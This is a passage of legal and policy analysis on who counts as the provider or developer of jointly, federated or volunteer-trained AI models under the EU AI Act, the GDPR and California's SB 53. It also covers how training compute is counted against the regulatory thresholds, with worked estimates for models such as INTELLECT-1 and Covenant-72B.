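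Defenders of management system standards can also point to distributed training, because some facts about a model leave no reliable trace in the finished weights. A tester who receives the hospitals' diagnostic model can measure how often it misses a tumour, but cannot find out whether all twelve hospitals had the right to use their patients' records. Only records made during development can show that, so a jointly trained model needs both testing and procedural requirements.

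Evidence on whether certification improves results is older and comes from other fields. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in total. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies that seek certification may already be better run, and matching them with similar companies corrects for this only in part. The study suggests that a management system can be good for business while doing little for safety, although injuries to workers are a poor proxy for harm to the people whom an AI system ranks or diagnoses. EN 18286 has been on sale only since July 2026, and the high-risk duties it supports do not begin until December 2027, so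 a comparable study of its effects is years away.

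## Who is the provider of a jointly trained model

Almost every requirement in EN 18286 and most duties in the AI Act apply to the provider. A company that trains a model alone and sells it under its own brand is clearly the provider. When twelve hospitals or a thousand volunteers train a model together, who counts as the provider depends on how one reads a single sentence in the Act, and the Commission has given only brief guidance on it.

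### The definition in the AI Act

According to *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, a provider can be an individual, a company, a public authority, an agency or any "other body". It must have developed the system or general-purpose model itself or had someone else do so. The provider must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not anyone pays.

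The Act does not define "develop". A hospital that trains a model on its own scans and sends back updates is arguably developing it, and so is a volunteer whose machine does a thousandth of the computing. A company that pays another firm to do all the work has the model developed. If developing a model or having it developed were the only test, a distributed project could have hundreds of providers.

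A jointly trained model's release helps narrow down who its provider is. Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways of doing this, such as a download, a cloud service, a mobile app, a copy on a customer's own computers, or an API, through which other software sends requests to a model that stays with its developer.

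Participants who keep a joint model to themselves may still be subject to the rules. The Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. Five banks that jointly train a language model and use it to answer customers' letters would probably meet this test. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, states that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

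The hospitals in case 2 have a system, not a general-purpose model, so "putting into service", which means supplying a system to its user for first use or starting to use one's own, also matters. If the coordinator supplies the diagnostic system to the hospitals under its own name, it is the provider and the hospitals are deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system under their authority. If there is no separate coordinator and each hospital runs its own copy under its own name, all twelve hospitals could be providers of what is technically the same system, each with its own conformity assessment.

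The condition about the name assigns the duties to whoever presents the product to the public as their own. This works less well for a project whose model has a name that no participant owns, and the Act does not specify whose name that would be.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission gives examples of who the provider of a general-purpose model is. Company A is the provider if it develops a model and places it on the market, or if company B develops the model on A's behalf and A places it on the market. A is also the provider if it uploads its model to an online repository that company C hosts, so a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, does not become the provider merely by storing the files.

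In the Commission's fourth example, several people or organisations build a model for a collaborative or consortium, which then releases it. The Commission writes that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", but the group itself can also be the provider, depending on the circumstances.

The Commission does not define a coordinator or explain when the consortium would be the provider instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says the answer depends on the facts and "contractual arrangements", but the Commission's wording does not mention contracts. A contract would presumably be evidence, though one that names a provider could hardly settle the matter if somebody else released the model. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, is closer to the Commission's wording and says only that the answer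 depends on the specific case.

One plausible reading is that who counts as the provider depends on the consortium's legal form. A consortium set up as a jointly owned company or a registered association can sign documents and be fined. If the consortium exists only as an agreement, the coordinator is the obvious party for an authority to write to.

The example also does not cover partners who train a model together and then release it separately, because the consortium in the example places the model on the market as a group. It does not cover high-risk systems either, so the hospitals could rely on it only by analogy.

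### The argument for one responsible party

The case for making the releasing party responsible for everything rests on three premises:

1. Someone must hold the documentation, so that authorities and companies that build on the model can find out how it was made.
2. Someone must be able to correct the model if it turns out to be faulty or dangerous.
3. The party that releases the model can arrange both, because it can refuse to release the model until the others have cooperated.

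Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines. All of these powers require a person or organization that can respond.

The argument works well for the hospitals if they have a coordinator. The coordinator has the training plan, every version of the weights and the test results. It lacks facts about the scans, such as who labelled them, but each hospital can report these without sending any patient records. The coordinator can also refuse faulty updates, supply a corrected model, and make reports and repairs a condition of taking part.

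For the volunteers in case 3, the argument depends on a core team. Such a team can log every update it accepts and publish a list of the data. But if volunteers choose their own training data, the team has to rely on what they report about it. The team also cannot delete old copies of the weights, though this problem comes more from open release than from joint training, since any company that publishes its weights has it too. The team's limited leverage over volunteers is a harder problem. The team can exclude them from the run, but it cannot obtain missing information from an anonymous volunteer who has already left.

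The third premise fails in case 4. The company that merges two models can document the merger, but it may know only what the other developers have published about the earlier training. Article 53 of the Act requires those developers to give information to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model into their systems, but this may not cover a company that merges the model into another model. The company may also never have dealt with the earlier developers, in which case it had no opportunity to arrange anything with them. It can withdraw or retrain its own version, but every other model that descends from the same faulty original keeps the fault.

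### Projects without an obvious provider

A volunteer project may have no legal entity. The words "other body" in the definition of a provider seem wide enough to cover an unincorporated group. A natural person can be a provider, so an authority might also treat the person who uploaded the weights as the provider.

The release must first be shown to be part of a commercial activity. A free release can qualify, but the European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its general handbook on EU product rules, suggests that occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not. Its criteria are how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends. A group of students who publish one model may therefore fall outside the Act, whereas a start-up that organises volunteers to promote its paid computing service probably does not. Similarly, when the Commission chose its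 compute criterion for general-purpose models, it set aside several models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research. According to a footnote in the 2025 guidelines, it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

Collecting a fine would be the next difficulty. EU competition law also applies to businesses regardless of their legal form, but the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2009) that the Commission must attribute an infringement to a legal person it can fine. If courts took the same approach to the AI Act, an authority would have to find a person or organisation behind the project. National law on associations would probably decide whether members have to pay.

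Sometimes one participant releases the joint model alone. Suppose a partner in a consortium copies the weights and sells access under its own brand. The partner seems to be the provider, even if the consortium agreement forbade the release, because it helped to develop the model and placed it on the market under its own name. It then has to document data it has never seen. If the consortium later publishes the model, the consortium could argue that it has placed nothing on the market because this is no longer the "first" making available. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument, but the text does not rule it out.

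If an outsider leaks a jointly trained model, people could be using a model that, on a literal reading, has no provider. An employee of a hosting company who publishes stolen weights has neither developed the model nor had it developed, and the consortium that developed it has not released it.

In another arrangement, developers publish only the training software. The program lets strangers' machines find one another, divide the work and save the resulting weights, but the developers run no machines and choose no data. Training software is not a model, so publishing it does not make anyone the provider of one. The most likely provider is whoever later offers the weights under their own name. The developers come closer to being a coordinator in the Commission's sense if they also start the run, select the data or brand the model. If they do none of this and the program publishes the weights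 automatically, neither the Act nor the guidelines identify a responsible party.

### Companies that modify a model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider. The European Commission draws an analogy with product law, where a thoroughly altered product may count as a new one. In its view, such a company becomes the provider of the new version only if its work significantly changes what the model is capable of, its generality or the systemic risk it poses.

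Generality is the range of tasks a model can perform. A company that trains a language model a little further on its own product manuals probably doesn't change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but one that continues the training on a huge collection of new text and images, producing a model for many new tasks, probably changes at least one of them. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

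In its general FAQ, however, the European Commission presents that fraction as though it were the test itself. The difference matters for changes that can take very little computation but may raise the systemic risk considerably, such as removing a model's refusals to help with weapons. An authority could still find such a change significant under the guidelines, but not under the FAQ's wording. The guidelines deserve more weight because the Commission formally approved their content. The company in case 4 that merges two models should also consider what the merged model can do, because merging may take little computation and still combine the strengths of both.

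It also matters who made the modification, because the test applies only to an actor that is distinct from the original provider and does not work on its behalf. In a footnote to the guidelines, the European Commission writes that an important factor may be "who has the control over the model's weights" and gives fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) through an API as an example. A company that downloads the weights and trains them on its own computers controls the result. If it instead uploads examples to the developer's service, the developer's computers adjust the weights, and the company can use the adjusted model but never holds the weights. The developer may then count as the one who modified the model, in which case the change belongs to the life cycle of the developer's own model. The developer could therefore have to document training on data that its customer selected.

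Control over the weights is a less useful criterion for joint training. Every hospital in case 2 holds a full copy of the model while training it, but only the coordinator holds the combined version and decides which updates go into it. This supports treating the coordinator as the party in control. In a peer-to-peer network where every machine has the same copy, every participant meets the criterion.

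A modifier that becomes a provider does not have to document the model's whole history. The table compares its duties with those of an ordinary provider and a provider that releases its model as open source.

| Duty | Provider | Provider of an open-source model without systemic risk | Modifier that becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | For the modification only |
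| Information for companies that build the model into their systems | Yes | No | For the modification only |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | For the data used in the modification |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | For the data used in the modification |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if established outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra duties for systemic risk | If the model has systemic risk | Not applicable | In full, if the original model had systemic risk |

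The limits in the last column make sense because a modifier cannot describe training it did not carry out. Anyone who wants the full history has to collect it from each company in the chain. A modifier whose change is not significant has none of these duties, so the data it added might not appear in any public summary. The European Commission accepts this to spare small developers, and says in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold.

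Article 25 sets a separate test for high-risk systems, under which whoever substantially modifies a system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if it is made after release, was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment, and either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. A hospital that retrains its copy of the diagnostic system on its own scans could therefore take over the coordinator's duties for that copy, perhaps without intending to.

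### Open-source models

An open-source licence may suit a volunteer project because the exemptions in the table remove much of the paperwork. The exemptions apply only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights and information on the model's architecture and use are public. Under the European Commission's strict reading, a research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has many users. A qualifying licence may require users to credit the authors or share derivatives on similar terms, and may place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

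The provider must not make money from access either. It may sell optional support, but it loses the exemptions if users must buy support to get the model, or if the model is available only on its own website, which carries paid advertising. Requiring users to provide personal data generally counts as monetisation too. A project that pays volunteers for machine time should still qualify, because the Commission looks at what users give in return for the model. A project that let only contributors of machine time download the model would probably not qualify, since anyone interested must be able to obtain it freely.

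The exemptions suit jointly trained models poorly. They excuse a core team from writing technical documentation, much of which it could produce from its own logs. The team must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and for the summary it may depend on what volunteers report about their data. The Commission explains that these duties remain because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind them.

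The provider of an open-source model must also cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3) (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. They do not help the hospitals either, because a high-risk system is subject to the Act whatever its licence.

A project outside the EU can also avoid being the provider by excluding use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". Without that exclusion, if the project supplies the model outside the Union to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe, the European Commission would normally treat the project as the model's provider. With it, the company becomes the provider. But a licence that forbids use in Europe is hardly free and open-source in the Commission's sense, so the company probably could not claim the exemptions.

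### The definition of developer in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bases a developer's duties on training a model rather than releasing it. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can meet this definition without selling anything or putting its name on the model.

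In California, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A Californian developer can have duties for a model that it never releases. EU law places duties on the provider who places the model on the market, although that provider may have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before training ends.

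The word "initiated" seems to suit joint training, because somebody usually starts the run, but the definition also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power for the model. Suppose ten independent companies each contribute 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a run of 2 × 10²⁶. The result is a frontier model, but no company has supplied more than 10²⁶ operations. There is no frontier developer if each company counts only its own machines, but the company that started the run is one if it also "used" its partners' machines. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the wording does not settle the question. The chapter also does not define "person", so it is unclear whether an unincorporated consortium counts as one.

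The revenue threshold would miss many consortia as well. SB 53 adds up the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Ten independent companies with $100 million each in annual revenue have $1 billion between them, but none is a large frontier developer.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about sharing a model during training. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment, so a coordinator can send unfinished weights to its partners without having to publish a transparency report. The AI Act probably has the same effect because it excludes development activity before a model reaches the market, but its definition of "making available" has no exception for development or evaluation.

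By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are difficult when many parties supply the computing power. Other American states have approached modification differently. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, Colorado's SB 205 of 2024 also placed developer duties on those who intentionally and substantially modify AI systems.

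### Joint controllership

EU data protection law can already hold several organisations responsible for one activity. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever determines why and how personal data is processed. Article 26 makes two or more parties joint controllers if they determine this together. They must agree on who performs each duty and tell the people whose data they process the essence of the agreement. Those people can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers. Under Article 82, a person who suffers damage can claim the full amount from any controller that bears some responsibility for it, and that controller can then recover the others' shares from them.

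The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), it held that a religious community was a joint controller with members who took notes during door-to-door preaching. The community had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and the Court did not require it to have access to the notes. In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising association had written rules and technical specifications for recording internet users' consent. The Court held that the association could be a joint controller with its members even without access to the data.

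An online clothing retailer that placed Facebook's "Like" button on its site was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards (*Fashion ID*, 2019). Joint responsibility therefore need not be equal, and it can differ from one stage to the next.

The hospitals in case 2 and their coordinator would probably be joint controllers for the training under the GDPR, because they decide together whether and how to build a diagnostic model from patient records. Never seeing a record would not exempt the coordinator. Developers of training software might also be joint controllers if they set binding rules for how participants use personal data, even though they are unlikely to be providers under the AI Act. Controller status under the GDPR depends on who influenced the decisions, while provider status under the AI Act depends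 mostly on who released the product.

The AI Act has no equivalent category of joint providers. Two bodies might each meet the definition of a provider, but no provision divides the duties between them or lets an injured person claim full compensation from either. Data protection law fills only part of the gap, because it does not apply to models trained without personal data and does not require a diagnostic system to be accurate in the way the AI Act does.

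### One provider or shared duties

Shared duties would make each party responsible for the parts of training it knows about. In case 2, only the hospital knows how it labelled its scans. If only the coordinator can be fined for bad data, the hospital has less reason to check its labels, though its agreement with the coordinator and its care for its own patients still give it some.

The size of the possible fine is another reason. Suppose five companies, each with a turnover of €10 billion, set up a small joint company with a turnover of €2 million to coordinate the training of a general-purpose model and release it. If one of the five were the provider, it could be fined 3% of its turnover, or €300 million. The joint company's fine would be limited to the fixed sum of €15 million, and it may be unable to pay even that. Unless authorities can hold the owners liable, the partners could choose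 as provider the company that would lose the least from a fine.

Opponents reply that shared duties blur accountability. If thirteen organisations must all check that the data are sound, each may assume that another has done so. A correction may have to wait until all of them agree, and an authority may spend months establishing who did what.

Joint controllership answers part of this objection, because an injured person can claim from any responsible controller without first working out each one's share. But an authority can also pursue the party that is easiest to reach, even when another has far more control over the problem. In the dispute that led to the Court's *Wirtschaftsakademie* judgment of 2018, a German data protection authority had ordered a small education company to deactivate its Facebook page because of how Facebook collected visitors' data. The Court found the company jointly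 responsible, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court later accepted that the authority could act against the company instead of Facebook, because this was the quicker way to stop the infringement.

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also divides responsibility, but within a single provider. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code's Commitment 8 requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. Providers must also give those assigned these tasks staff, money, information and computing power. A consortium could adopt the same scheme and, for example, assign the assurance role to a member that took no part in the training, but the commitment would not make that member answerable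 to the authorities.

For the hospitals, it would probably be better to make one provider responsible for the finished system and give each hospital narrower duties to report truthfully about its data and help correct faults. The authority would then know whom to contact, and the hospitals would remain responsible for facts that only they can know. The AI Act makes one party the provider but leaves most of the hospitals' duties to their agreement with the coordinator.

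The same solution is less suitable for volunteers. Someone who lends a graphics card for a weekend has little influence over the model, so full liability would be disproportionate and would drive most people away. Such liability would also not help much if the project has no core team, because an authority could hold a thousand people responsible and still not find anyone able to correct the model.

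## Training compute and the boundary of a model

A provider's duties depend on whether the participants have trained a general-purpose model and, if so, whether it has systemic risk. Legislators and the Commission base both distinctions mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A company that owns all the machines can total these operations from its own records, but a joint project must also decide whose operations count toward the model.

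### Why rules count operations

Training compute avoids two problems with testing what a model can do, which a regulator might otherwise prefer. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts because it has to reserve its machines in advance. Any list of tests is also open to dispute. The European Commission decided against listing the tasks that every general-purpose model must perform, because the models and their uses vary too much.

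Compute also reflects both the number of weights and the amount of training data, and language models have generally improved as both have grown. Doubling either one roughly doubles the number of operations, so one threshold can replace separate limits for size and data. However, the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and may later also use benchmarks (standardised tests).

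### Four thresholds

| Threshold | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Commission guidelines | Indicates that a model is a general-purpose model, if it can also generate certain kinds of output |
| More than one third of the original model's training compute | Commission guidelines | Indicates that whoever modified the model has become a provider |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Article 51 of the AI Act | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk |
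| More than 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Makes a broadly capable model a frontier model |

The 10²³ FLOP criterion applies to models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. The Commission gives most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The figure is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) presents it as a fixed rule, but the guidelines allow exceptions. They exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech, and they include an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

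The consultation draft had proposed a lower figure of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Even the higher figure covers a few hundred models. The technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

The EU AI Act itself sets the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that its model will reach it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception because it does not match the most advanced models, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on its safety measures to escape the systemic-risk classification because, in the Commission's view, a model with mitigations still poses the underlying risks.

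Providers are supposed to estimate their compute before the main training run and, if the estimate is below 10²⁵, to keep tracking the total. An early estimate works well for a company that has rented its machines for six months. A volunteer project whose members come and go may not know how much compute it will have in three months, so its running total matters more than its first estimate.

SB 53's compute total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The law has no detailed counting rules like those in the annex to the Commission's guidelines.

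### What the Commission counts

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, only operations that directly contribute to changes in its weights count. To find out whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must use a cumulative count of all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. One model can therefore have two correct totals. The table shows the cumulative count.

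| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Experiments that only teach the developers something |
| Generating synthetic training data that are not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs |
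| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Training compute also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer discards. If a developer has a model write 100 texts and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to choose the ten.

Neither definition mentions where the machines are or who owns them. Suppose the company in case 1 performs 4 × 10²⁴ operations in each of its three data centres. No site reaches 10²⁵, but the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold.

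The count also covers the model's whole life, which in the European Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before and after release. If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, the model passes the threshold during the second round of training, even if the provider gives the new version another name.

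### Two methods of estimation

A provider may use any method of estimation if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. If a provider estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, so it may be slightly above the threshold. The margin allows for uncertainty and does not entitle a provider to reduce its estimate by 30%.

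The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of processors, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak performance of one processor in FLOP per second, and *U* the average share of that peak that the training achieves. If the number of processors changes, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the processors differ, the provider uses a weighted average of their peak performance.

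One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 processor-hours. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

which is just above the criterion for a general-purpose model. The utilisation is an assumption, though, and at 40% the same model would have 8.6 × 10²² FLOP and fall below it.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. The provider works out how many operations the model needs to process one portion of data and multiplies this by the number of portions. For many large language models, this comes to approximately

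*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words on which the model trains. The 6 has a simple origin. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to change the weights. The formula suits dense models, in which every weight is active for every token. It would overstate the compute of a model that uses only some of its weights at a time.

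### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights, and its participants trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

INTELLECT-1's training compute is 60% of the 10²³ FLOP criterion, so it would still be below the criterion if the estimate were off by 30%. It would have been well above the 10²² FLOP criterion in the consultation draft. The current criterion suggests that INTELLECT-1 is not a general-purpose model, though it could still be one if it were exceptionally versatile for its compute.

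Covenant-72B, a larger model that independent participants trained over the internet, has 72 billion weights and saw about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is almost five times the criterion for a general-purpose model and about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk. The number of training tokens would have to be below about 230 billion to bring the model under 10²³, or above 23 trillion to take it past 10²⁵. Covenant-72B is therefore probably a general-purpose model, and whoever counts as its provider has the ordinary duties if the model is on the EU market. The duties for systemic risk would apply only if the Commission designated the model, which it can do below the threshold if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

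### Merged and averaged weights

When a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, the compute used for all of them counts towards the cumulative total. This rule suits federated and decentralised training, where the coordinator typically averages the participants' work. If twenty volunteers each contribute 10²² useful operations, the model's total is 2 × 10²³, although no volunteer came near the criterion.

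The rule has odd results in case 4, where a company merges two finished models. Averaging two models of 10 billion weights takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, while training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²². The company will therefore never reach the one-third criterion through the merger alone, even though the compute used to train both original models counts toward the new one. The Commission states the rule on merged weights only for the cumulative count. It is less certain that the rule also applies to the 10²³ criterion, but if it doesn't, a merged model would seem to have had hardly any training.

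Compute is also harder to count if the two models share an ancestor. Suppose one company trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others each fine-tune a copy with another 5 × 10²³. Each copy then has a total of 6.5 × 10²⁴. If the copies are merged, adding their totals gives 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Counting the base model's training only once gives 7 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The annex does not mention this case. Counting the shared training once makes more sense, since the machines performed those operations only once, but a company can do so only if it knows that the models are related.

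### Three modifiers who each add a quarter

If a company continues to train a dense model without changing its size, the number of weights cancels out, and the one-third criterion becomes one third of the original number of tokens. For Covenant-72B this would be about 370 billion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would have caught small changes to large models and missed large changes to small ones.

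Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Company A downloads it and trains it further with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the original compute. Company B, which has no connection with A, does the same to A's version, and company C does the same to B's. Together they have added 75% of the original compute, more than twice the one-third limit, but each company is below the limit.

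Neither the chapter on modifiers nor the annex explains whether to add the three contributions together. The wording favours treating them separately, since the criterion concerns the compute each modifier used for its own modification. Separate treatment is also more practical, because C may not know what A and B did and cannot answer for their data. It makes no difference whether "the original model" means the first company's release or the version each modifier received. Under the second reading, B added only 20% and C about 17%.

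The case for adding them is that the criterion is meant to identify models that have changed a great deal, and C's version has. That case is much stronger if the companies are not really independent. Three subsidiaries that divide one training plan among themselves are making one modification, and an authority would have good reason to treat it as one.

The cumulative count makes the problem worse. C started from existing weights, so the earlier compute counts towards its model, which has

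6 × 10²⁴ + 3 × (1.5 × 10²⁴) = 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act therefore presumes that C's model has high-impact capabilities. But C is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company is not responsible for changes that strangers made. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, but no one is clearly required to notify the European Commission. The Commission could rely on its underlying test of a significant change and treat C as the provider because C's training took the model over the threshold. C might reasonably object that its contribution was no larger than A's.

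For modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the substitute limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For most models this is stricter than a third of the actual compute. A company that adds 5 × 10²² FLOP to a model trained with 10²⁴ has added only 5%, but if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it exceeds the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²² and becomes a provider. Modifiers can avoid this problem when the original developer publishes its token count, because they can then estimate the compute.

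### Rejected, duplicated and checking work in a volunteer run

Training on volunteers' machines often involves computation whose results never reach the model. A coordinator may reject an update because it arrived late or looks wrong, give two machines the same task to compare their answers, or run its own calculations to check a volunteer's results. The Commission's annex does not cover these situations, so whether this work counts as training compute depends on the annex's general rules and closest examples.

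Under the narrow definition, which applies to the 10²³ criterion, most of this work should not count, because rejected updates and checks never change the shared weights. If two machines perform the same task and the coordinator uses only one answer, the task counts once. If the coordinator averages both answers into the model, both machines contributed directly to the weights, so the definition, read literally, counts both, even though the second may have added little.

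The cumulative count is less clear. An update that the coordinator rejected as faulty contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. But if the coordinator tests 100 sound updates and keeps the ten that improve the model most, the case closely resembles the Commission's example of the 100 generated texts, and by analogy the compute for all 100 updates would count. A check that only detects cheating is diagnostic and probably does not count, but one that ranks updates by quality helps to improve the model and arguably does.

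The two methods of estimation can give quite different results for such a run. Suppose the volunteers' machines perform 1.5 × 10²³ operations in all, as follows:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Updates that the coordinator used | 9.0 × 10²² |
| Rejected updates | 3.0 × 10²² |
| Duplicates for comparison | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Checks | 0.6 × 10²² |

A hardware-based estimate, calculated from the machines' total running time, is 1.5 × 10²³, which is above the criterion for a general-purpose model. An architecture-based estimate, calculated from the tokens behind the accepted updates, is 9 × 10²², which is below it. The gap is wider than the 30% margin allows, and it arises because the estimates measure different things, not because of measurement error. The coordinator can correct the hardware-based estimate by subtracting the work that does not count, but only if it has recorded that work separately.

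For volunteer projects, the architecture-based method is usually the better choice because the coordinator knows the size of the model and can log how many tokens each accepted update covered. The other method requires the type, running time and utilisation of every machine, most of which the coordinator could learn only from the volunteers. If the coordinator selects updates by quality, it should include the compute behind the rejected ones when it checks the 10²⁵ threshold.

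### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics object that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Leading developers use more compute every year, so a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models comes to include ordinary ones. At the same time, better training methods achieve the same capability with less compute, so a model that would once have needed 10²⁵ FLOP may later fall below the threshold. A legislator worried about burdens on industry would raise the threshold, while one worried about a particular dangerous capability would lower it. The AI Act leans towards raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed level of danger.

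In the Commission's own sample of small models, compute tracks size only loosely. A language model with 600 million weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and meets the criterion. One with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and does not, although it is more than six times as large and may well be more capable. Distillation weakens the connection further, since a new model can learn from a powerful one without the powerful model's training compute being added to its own. Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when it answers a question, and many recent models give better answers when they can compute for longer. A concern specific to distributed training is that authorities will find it harder to notice a large run when the hardware is widely dispersed.

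Defenders can accept most of this and still prefer compute as a first filter. With a threshold, a developer can find out early and with little effort whether it needs to look more closely at its duties. Mistakes can then be corrected model by model, because a provider above 10²⁵ can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model below it. This is a fair reply for single companies, but it works less well for volunteers, who may have nobody to prepare the evidence for a rebuttal, and it does not solve the problem of successive modifiers.

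Most of the political argument has been about raising the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the figure at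 10²⁵ (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). It also obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation.

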